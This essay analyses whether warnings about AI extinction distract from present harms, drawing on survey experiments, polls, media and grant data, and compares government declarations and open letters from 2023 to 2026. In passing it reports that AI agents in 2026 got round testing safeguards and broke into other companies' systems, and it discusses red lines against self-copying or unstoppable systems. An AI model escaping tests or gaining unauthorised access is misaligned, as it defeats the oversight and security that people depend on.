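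Climate change had been in the news for decades before the pandemic, and Evensen and colleagues suggest it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Few people had thought about AI causing extinction before 2023, so that concern may be easier to displace. But bias and loss of control are both dangers of AI, so worry should spread more easily between them than between a virus and the climate.

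### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

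Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about harms that AI causes now, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences between the groups would come from the content and not the writing.

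Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They answered up to three questions:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The February study used the capability question, the May study used the other two, and the June study used all three. The table gives the effects of reading the extinction headlines. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since a few results will look significant by chance.

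| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
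| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not reliably change what they thought of present harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, but only the February one is clearly different from zero after adjustment. The one negative estimate is the May result for impact, where people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious. The distraction argument predicts this effect, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger June study did not reproduce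 it.

Participants also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm as about equal. The University of Zurich called the study the first to provide systematic data on the question.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the study, goes further, saying the results show that extinction headlines increase concern about immediate risks. The February result supports this, but the effect was weaker in June, so "no consistent effect" is a safer reading.

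### What the experiments leave out

None of the three questions measures how worried people are. Someone may accept that AI could destroy humanity without worrying about it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the capability question mixes likelihood with impact, so they split it up for the May study. The capability question is also the only one for which they report that extinction headlines raised concern about extinction.

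Participants also don't have to prioritize one kind of risk over the other in their ratings. They can give both nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper editor can lead the front page with only one.

By February 2024, Americans had been hearing warnings about extinction for almost a year. If those warnings had already made people less concerned about bias, they would have done so in all four groups, so comparing the groups could not have shown it. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, which is much smaller than the effect of a year of news.

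Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They do not report whether headlines about present harms lowered concern about extinction, and a commenter under the blog post pointed out that one result does not imply the other. Anyone could make the comparison, because the researchers had one group read only about immediate harms and have published their data. Until somebody does, the experimental evidence bears on the distraction argument and hardly at all on safety researchers' fear of dilution.

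The closest thing to a test of that fear is a study of campaign messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

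Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms because this could create public demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. The study does not show that hearing about jobs makes anyone less afraid of extinction. But it suggests that campaigns may stop mentioning extinction even if nobody's fear of it has changed, because a campaign with room for one slogan will choose the one that tests best. The messages date from 2025, before AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other companies, and messages about existential risk might test better now.

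### Polls in 2026

Americans have become familiar with both kinds of warning, and most now have a poor opinion of AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were the reverse. Question wording affects such figures a good deal. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it.

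Many people evidently worry about both kinds of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were "much more worried" about humans using AI to harm others. His remark suggests that at least 73% were also concerned about such misuse. If so, at least 46% were concerned about both, because the two percentages add up to at least 146%. Misuse is not quite the same as present harm, since it includes future bioweapons as well as today's fraud.

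Changes over time also fit poorly with a finite pool of worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. One would expect liberals to care more about discrimination, so if that concern displaced fear of extinction, their figure should have risen more slowly than conservatives'. Liberals also seem more alarmed about AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The growing fear of extinction has not displaced more ordinary worries either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans were concerned about AI taking jobs,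 and that most wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

These polls mostly compare groups, but *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) comes closer to comparing individuals. In the survey answers it analyzed, people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable tended to be more concerned about misinformation and weak regulation.

The distraction argument looks weak for the public. Extinction headlines do not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and people who fear one kind of risk often fear the other. The polls suggest that hearing about present harms also does little to reduce fear of extinction, but without an experiment this is only an inference, because liberals' fear of extinction might have risen even faster if they had heard less about other harms.

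### Speeches, newspapers and grants

The pandemic studies found that attention can fall while worry stays the same, so opinion polls may fail to detect crowding out where attention is scarce. Researchers can measure attention directly in some of these places.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all substantive speech in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of AI debate connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these figures imply that speech about AI and work tripled, from about 0.19% of all speech to 0.57%, without pushing aside speech about AI's other effects, which grew from about 0.87% to 1.13%. Those other effects include everything from school homework to loss of control, so extinction could still have become a smaller part of that speech.

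*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that articles on AI risk grew from 0.31% of all Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. After a twenty-five-fold increase, one kind of risk could lose half its share of the coverage and still get about twelve times as much space as before. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reported incidents into 14 themes and finds some gaining share and others losing it. Here too, a falling share does not by itself show that coverage of a theme has fallen, because shares add up to 100% and some theme must lose share whenever another gains it.

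*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined a small sample of 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI published up to October 2023. It classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not about risk. After the release of ChatGPT, articles on both kinds of risk became more common, but those on short-term risks increased faster. No politician or campaign group in the sample wrote about long-term risk. A member of the research team co-wrote one of the articles, whose title means roughly "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", so a colleague classified it. The study put each article in only one category, so it can't show how often writers discussed both kinds of risk.

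None of this suggests that warnings about extinction dominated press coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, similarly found that news coverage emphasises tangible harms to society more than academic research on AI risk does.

The best evidence on funding is older. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a late 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked at grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction risk, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million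 for work on present harms, without giving a timeline.

The author, who works in AI governance, admits that grants take months to arrange and that funders' priorities could shift later. The grants also show only that these groups did not lose money, not what they would have received without the publicity about extinction.

The same post estimates how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for other topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, but the interest appeared to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and reduce searches for copyright. The author calls this weak evidence because unmeasured events could have influenced both interest in existential risk and the other searches.

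### Ten days of hearings

People's concerns about present harms and catastrophic risk can rise together, but institutions still have to divide limited time between them. Suppose a parliamentary committee has three members, and each is as worried about bias as about loss of control. The first rates both worries at three out of ten, the second at six and the third at nine. Their worries are perfectly correlated, perhaps because some people are more nervous about technology than others. But the correlation doesn't show how the chair will divide ten days of hearings, and if the committee spends seven on bias, it has three left for loss of control.

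Whether concern about one risk takes time away from another depends on whether it increases the total time available. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends half of its ten days on loss of control. A campaign about bias then persuades parliament to double the committee's time, and the share for loss of control falls to 30%. Loss of control now gets six days instead of five. If the total had stayed at ten days, a 30% share would have been only three.

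The Wall Street Journal and the 33 parliaments gave more room to AI as a whole, so attention to one kind of risk could grow without reducing attention to the other. A summit has a fixed amount of time. At the two-day Bletchley summit, according to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The post treats this as some evidence of crowding out, though weaker than the evidence against it from President Biden's executive order of the same week. The order did not have to fit into two days, and it addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models.

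The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in the blog post about Hoes and Gilardi's study, used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He separates individual opinions, which the study measured, from the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks crowding out has not happened among coalitions either, and that the safety and ethics camps have benefited from each other since the executive order despite their reluctance to work together. The post's author instead repeats the complaint that ethics concerns have made "safety" a suspect word in Washington. Both are judgements about politics that a survey experiment can't settle.

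An agency that handles both present harms and catastrophic risk has a fixed staff and budget for the year, so work on one leaves less for the other. Over several years, though, legislators may give it more money if a wider range of voters wants it to succeed. Finding out whether they do would require budgets broken down by kind of risk, from before and after the agency took on both.

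## What governments signed from 2023 to 2026, and what the texts kept

Diplomats who write a declaration on AI decide which dangers to name and what to promise about each. Governments issued six main declarations between November 2023 and November 2026. Four came out of the summits at Bletchley Park, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Finland and Norway started the fifth, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, in September 2026. The sixth, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting France hosted that November. It has little in common with the 2025 Paris summit statement, which France also hosted.

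| Text | Signatories | US | China | Present harms | Loss of control | Commitments specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Bias, fairness and privacy in a list of ten; deceptive content | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Further summits |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | "the full spectrum of AI risks" | Models that could evade human oversight | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the next summit |
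| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | Yes | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | None | Observatories on jobs and on energy use |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | None, apart from AI's demand for energy and natural resources | None | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries, European Commission | No | No | None | "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | None by the signatories; they ask companies for testing before release |
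| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries, 9 companies | No | No | Misuse for cyberattacks only | "model misalignment, including loss of control" | Ways to shut models down; published test findings; whistleblower channels |

Published counts of signatories vary, partly because some lists stayed open. Press reports gave 61 signatories for the 2025 Paris statement, but the list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada has 60. The New Delhi declaration began with 88 endorsers. An Indian government notice, NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, later announced additional endorsers, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89.

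The Paris Call's list of endorsers changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and was open to new endorsements. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

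### Seoul: both agendas and a deadline

Like the Bletchley signatories, the ministers who met in Seoul addressed both present harms and catastrophic risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes them as calling it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". Kamala Harris had used nearly the same phrase in London six months earlier. The ministers also listed factors that might matter in judging the danger of a frontier model. Some were about the model itself, such as its capabilities, propensities and resistance to attack. Others were about where people deploy it, the larger system they build it into, and its reach.

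An ethics researcher would ask about those last items, since a mediocre program that a welfare office runs on a million claimants can hurt more people than a better one in a laboratory. The Seoul statement came closer than the other five texts to judging both kinds of harm by one set of criteria. But the ministers wrote only that the criteria "may include" these items, and Computer Weekly criticized the statement as lacking specificity.

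It did contain one plan with a date. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the countries had "set the ambition" of developing proposals on thresholds for severe risk with companies, civil society and academics in time for the French summit in February 2025. A threshold here is a level of capability, such as being able to evade human oversight, above which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The ambition was weaker than a promise, but anyone could check at the summit whether the proposals existed.

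Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, had signed voluntary commitments the day before. Before the same summit, leading developers were to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. The Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

### Paris in 2025: more subjects, fewer dangers

The Paris statement covered more subjects than the Bletchley one, including digital divides, market concentration, energy, labour markets, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. But it uses the word "risks" only once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", and it does not mention bias or loss of control.

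A statement can therefore cover more subjects while naming fewer dangers. The signatories treated jobs mainly as a subject for study, through a network of observatories. They wanted energy to be sustainable, with an observatory at the International Energy Agency. They listed safety, human rights, gender equality and consumer protection as matters for "a global reflection". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention Seoul's thresholds.

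The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, though little in it was binding. According to Hallam (2025), *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, for Deutsche Welle, a British spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not adequately address some "harder questions" on national security. JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, although the declaration puts no duty on any company. His targets were two European laws, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the GDPR, which protects personal data.

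One of Vance's complaints does bear on the statement. He contrasted protecting a child from a predator with preventing an adult from "accessing an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". The American vice-president regarded government action against misinformation as a threat to free speech. The drafters had cut their list of dangers down to information integrity, so the only danger left in the 2025 text was one that Washington disputed. This is evidence against the assumption, which safety researchers often make, that present harms are the easy part of a joint text.

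### New Delhi: no dangers and 89 endorsers

The New Delhi Declaration, endorsed a year later, does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety" or "rights". Its endorsers say it is important to understand the "potential security aspects" of AI. They also note the growing demand for energy and natural resources, and favour energy-efficient systems in response. The rest is about spreading AI's benefits, such as through affordable access, shared research infrastructure and retraining.

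The declaration also does not commit its endorsers to anything. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In six places the endorsers "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook, a diplomatic phrase that means a government acknowledges a document without necessarily agreeing with it. The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States.

Nothing said at the summit changed the declaration's wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, eight days before the summit opened. It differs from the final version only in a few errors that were later corrected and in blanks left for country names. Amba Kak's complaint that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" was therefore about a text that diplomats had settled before the delegates arrived.

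### Why loss of control came back

By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, and some of the people building such agents were publicly warning that development was moving too fast. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that if three leaders from the arms industry had said they were losing control of what they made, "we would have intervened", according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* ("AI warnings have got Støre phoning abroad", 2026). Five days later, he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call.

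Governments agree much more easily on events than on forecasts. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with what had already happened, stating that "we have seen" capable AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. In October 2023, diplomats had cut a warning in the Bletchley draft that AI systems "may seek" influence and reduce human control.

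The leaders then make three demands:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
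- **UN member states** should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

These ideas are concrete, but the leaders have committed to little. They ask companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, although only a government can make testing mandatory, and none of them promises a law. They reuse Seoul's thresholds as the trigger for an institution that doesn't exist yet, but still set no numbers or date.

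At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later and listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Macron had his own text.

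### What the Paris Call obliges anyone to do

The Paris Call is the most specific of the six. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face signed it alongside governments. Developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" during training, internal use and after release. Including internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has it. Developers also agree to disclose known risks and limitations.

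All parties agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. After a year, an outsider could check at least two of these commitments by looking for the repository and asking each government where an employee should report such risks.

Other passages are softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets nobody in could argue that this is its existing practice. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the signatories had set no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was weak. The drafters strengthened one line as more signatories joined. In the version on the Canadian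 site, the signatories want quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification".

The Paris Call offers almost nothing to people harmed by ordinary software. Its only passage on liability concerns "large-scale damages", and the signatories' reasons include giving AI companies legal certainty. That passage would not cover a person wrongly refused a benefit, and the whistleblower channel might not cover an employee who discovered that a hiring tool was biased. Of the four civil society groups on the Canadian list, LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect work on AI safety, and Ifri is a foreign policy institute. The list includes no organisation from the AI ethics community.

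France dealt with one present harm separately. On 10 November, at the Paris Peace Forum, governments signed a charter on making AI safer for children, which the French presidency (Élysée) published as *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026). The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported that dozens of countries had signed and that speakers told the forum children must never be exposed to untested AI models. This approach is close to the separate processes that Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended in 2025. Of the six declarations, only Bletchley and Seoul are joint statements in the full sense.

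### Did breadth win signatures?

The New Delhi statement, which names no dangers, and the 2025 Paris statement, which names one, have the most signatories. Bletchley and Seoul cover more kinds of danger but have fewer signatories. At first sight, this refutes the claim that covering more kinds of danger brings in more governments.

But the totals depend mostly on who was invited. Sunak invited a small group to Bletchley, and all 28 countries there signed. In Paris, by the signatories' own account, people from more than 100 countries took part, so with 58 signatures, over 40 countries may have been represented in some way without signing. A fairer comparison is to check which of the 28 Bletchley countries signed the later texts.

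| Text | Dangers named | Countries in total | Of the 28 Bletchley countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Present and catastrophic | 28 | 28 |
| Seoul | Present and catastrophic | 27 | 25 |
| Paris statement 2025 | One present harm | 58 | 22 |
| New Delhi | None | 87 | 26 |
| Call for Control | Loss of control | 20 | 10 |
| Paris Call 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | 9 | 5 |

Between 22 and 28 of the original countries signed each of the four summit texts, whether the text named both kinds of danger, one or neither. The total rose from 28 to 87 because new countries signed. Naming more kinds of danger neither gained nor lost many signatures, at least while the commitments stayed weak. The Bletchley signatories, including China and the United States, even accepted the word "catastrophic", which suggests that governments will name almost any danger if nobody has to do anything specific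 about it.

The number of signatories drops with the two autumn texts of 2026, and only Canada and the Netherlands signed all six. The most natural explanation is that specific duties put governments off, and there is earlier evidence for this from Bletchley. Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration there. Out-Law News reported that the next day, with the same host and the same dangers under discussion, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies on a plan for government agencies to test new models before and after release.

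That comparison is also imperfect, because the second day's talks were for a smaller circle of like-minded governments, and China may never have been offered the chance to sign. The autumn texts have a similar problem. Støre and Stubb collected signatures by telephone over a few days, and Macron collected them around a single meeting attended by about 50 people, many by video. A foreign ministry that needs a month to clear a text could not have signed in time. The Paris Call went from six governments to nine overnight, and either list may grow further.

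Weak commitments alone are also not enough to win signatures. The 2025 Paris statement committed its signatories to very little, yet six of the Bletchley countries did not sign it: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A year later, all of them except Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, whose drafters had dropped the passages on gender equality, human rights and misinformation and added respect for national sovereignty. Governments seem to object to certain words almost as readily as to duties, and the words that lost signatures in 2025 came from the ethics side of the agenda.

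Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although the text is vaguer on governance than the Paris statement and, on security, mentions only "potential security aspects". Either Britain's standards had changed in a year or the reasons it gave in 2025 for not signing the Paris statement were not the whole explanation.

### Access in place of bias

The Call for Control may have gained support by covering a second subject, though a different one, access to AI's benefits and expertise. The leaders say that tighter oversight must not leave some countries further behind in benefiting from AI, and they want every region to have its own access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed, along with ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of these countries has a leading AI laboratory to regulate, so a text about controlling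 other countries' laboratories offers them little unless they also get a share of the technology or the science.

This looks like a trade in which rich countries that fear losing control of AI get more signatures, and poorer countries that fear being left without it get a sentence about access. That is a guess, since nobody has published the negotiations, and these governments may instead have signed because the summer's break-ins alarmed them. But ten of the Call's 20 countries were not at Bletchley, so its supporters are not just a subset of the Bletchley group.

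If the guess is right, it matters for the argument that a shared agenda widens agreement. Baum and later Stix and Maas imagined people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI supporting each other's measures. The government texts of 2026 instead pair catastrophic risk with development. Neither autumn text has a line on discrimination, privacy or surveillance.

### Other explanations

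A summit's host writes the first draft, and the texts closely reflect the hosts' interests. Britain wanted to talk about frontier models, France in 2025 wanted investment, and India wanted affordable access. France is the best evidence that the host's identity doesn't fully determine the text. The same president presided over the statement of February 2025, which leaves out loss of control, and the call of November 2026, which mentions it. What the French government was willing to put in writing changed in those 21 months.

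The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Trump administration refused in Paris a few weeks after taking office. The change of government explains much of what happened in 2025, but not why the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, so the wording must have mattered too, or perhaps relations with India. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in Macron's meeting, according to Stanciuc, but the United States still did not sign. A different American president might have done so. The change of government does not explain China's record, since China signed three of the four summit texts but not the one at Seoul, which the United States signed.

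The incidents of summer 2026 probably best explain why loss of control came back at all, since the leaders cite them in the Call and Støre had already been phoning colleagues about the companies' warnings. They explain less well who signed, because India and Brazil had the same news as Kenya and Germany but did not sign at launch.

Six texts are too few to separate these causes, because the causes changed together. The two texts with the most specific demands are also the only two that name loss of control while leaving out bias. Governments wrote only these two after the break-ins, and only these two came from outside the summit series. No government text has yet combined specific duties on present harms with specific duties on loss of control. Until one does, nobody can say whether such a text would attract governments that a narrow text does not, or repel both those that dislike talk of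 discrimination and those that dislike talk of superhuman machines.

### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Two texts planned for 2027 may add cases. Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in June. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported in August that the government had published a broad outline for it, but that was before the Call and the Paris Call, so the Swiss may revise their plans. Switzerland has signed all four summit texts, but it was not on the Call's list at launch or on the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call.

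Britain has proposed a more demanding global agreement, which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called the proposed text the Manchester Compact and gave it four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The first three are close to what the Call's signatories asked for. The list includes neither bias nor misinformation, though Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported that Burnham's first speech to the United Nations included plans for a disinformation centre.

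Britain did not sign the Paris Call in September but has since moved closer to it. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham joined the meeting behind the Call. Three days later, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) committed Britain to deeper cooperation, including on international governance, with Norway, one of the Call's two founders.

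The G20 is harder to persuade than either. It has 19 member countries, besides the European and African Unions, and at least eight of them signed one of the autumn texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and India signed neither, and according to Stan, President Trump rejects the push for global rules. All three endorsed the New Delhi text, so Burnham could probably get them to sign a compact that only takes note of issues. Getting them to accept independent checks on their own companies would probably be harder.

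## What scientists and coalitions signed in 2025 and 2026

Scientists and campaigners can be blunter in open letters than diplomats can in declarations, because they don't need a foreign ministry to clear the wording. They can also choose how many subjects to cover. Between September 2025 and November 2026 they published three texts that drew on concerns about both present harms and catastrophic risk, and two that kept to a single concern. Several people signed at least three of the five, so differences between the lists of signatories are probably due more to wording than the differences between Bletchley and New Delhi are.

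### Ten possible red lines

On 22 September 2025, as leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Red lines are things that AI systems must never do, or that people must never do with them. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank, run the campaign. According to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), ten Nobel laureates signed at launch, along with scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

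In one sentence, the signatories warn that AI could worsen both present harms and catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". They add that many experts expect people to find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI. They urge governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

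The organisers leave scientists and diplomats to decide where the lines should be, but offer ten examples. Six concern how people use AI, and would forbid handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, mass surveillance and social scoring, passing AI off as a person, using AI to make sexual images of children or to manipulate them covertly, and swaying whole populations through superhuman persuasion. Four concern the systems themselves, and would forbid the uncontrolled release of hacking agents, systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy or improve themselves without permission, and systems that nobody could shut down immediately if people lost control of them.

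Rights campaigners worry most about how AI is used and safety researchers about the systems themselves, but there are exceptions. The shutdown rule, for example, comes from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which dozens of civil society organisations supported five years before the disputes over the pause letter.

None of the ten examples would stop a hiring program from rejecting Black applicants more often than white ones. A ban suits acts that are wrong every time, such as producing sexual images of children. Bias is usually a matter of degree, because every classifier makes mistakes and what matters is how many and about whom. A regulator would need audits and limits on error rates, which fit badly into a list of prohibitions. The organisers had warned of human rights violations, but by choosing red lines they more or less excluded bias, the ethics community's most familiar concern.

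The agenda has since narrowed. The organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months and report that the same six subjects "surfaced independently" at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass unemployment and human rights violations, both in the original call, are not on the list. The same people convened all six workshops, so "independently" may overstate how separate the discussions were.

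The organisers openly describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which is almost exactly what Jessica Galissaire complained of after the Paris summit. But a low common denominator is less of a problem in a ban than in a declaration, because even a treaty that only forbids AI from launching nuclear weapons imposes a limit.

### One demand, many reasons

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its short introduction lists concerns including "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", loss of civil liberties and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction.

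The petition comes close to an incompletely theorized agreement, because its signatories share one demand but have very different reasons for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, quotes some of them. Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, wants "morally informed parameters" for the technology. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, wants no such system released until its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, writes about human rights. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies".

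Gordon-Levitt is describing products that companies already sell, and a ban on superintelligence would leave all of them on the market. The drafters also list lost jobs and lost liberties, which sound like present harms, but they attribute them to a system that doesn't exist yet. The statement therefore uses reasons from both agendas to support a remedy from only one. Someone who has already lost a job to a program can sign it and gain nothing directly, except perhaps some restraint on the companies responsible.

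The statement's signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They also included the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. When the list had passed 50,000, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories. The statement made only one demand, so they didn't have to agree on a broader agenda.

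The signatories do not all agree on what they demanded. Stuart Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another scientist who signed told readers of Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text supports either reading, because nobody has said who would declare a scientific consensus or how to measure public buy-in. The prohibition amounts to a safety test if both conditions can be met within a few years, but it is permanent if either is practically out of reach.

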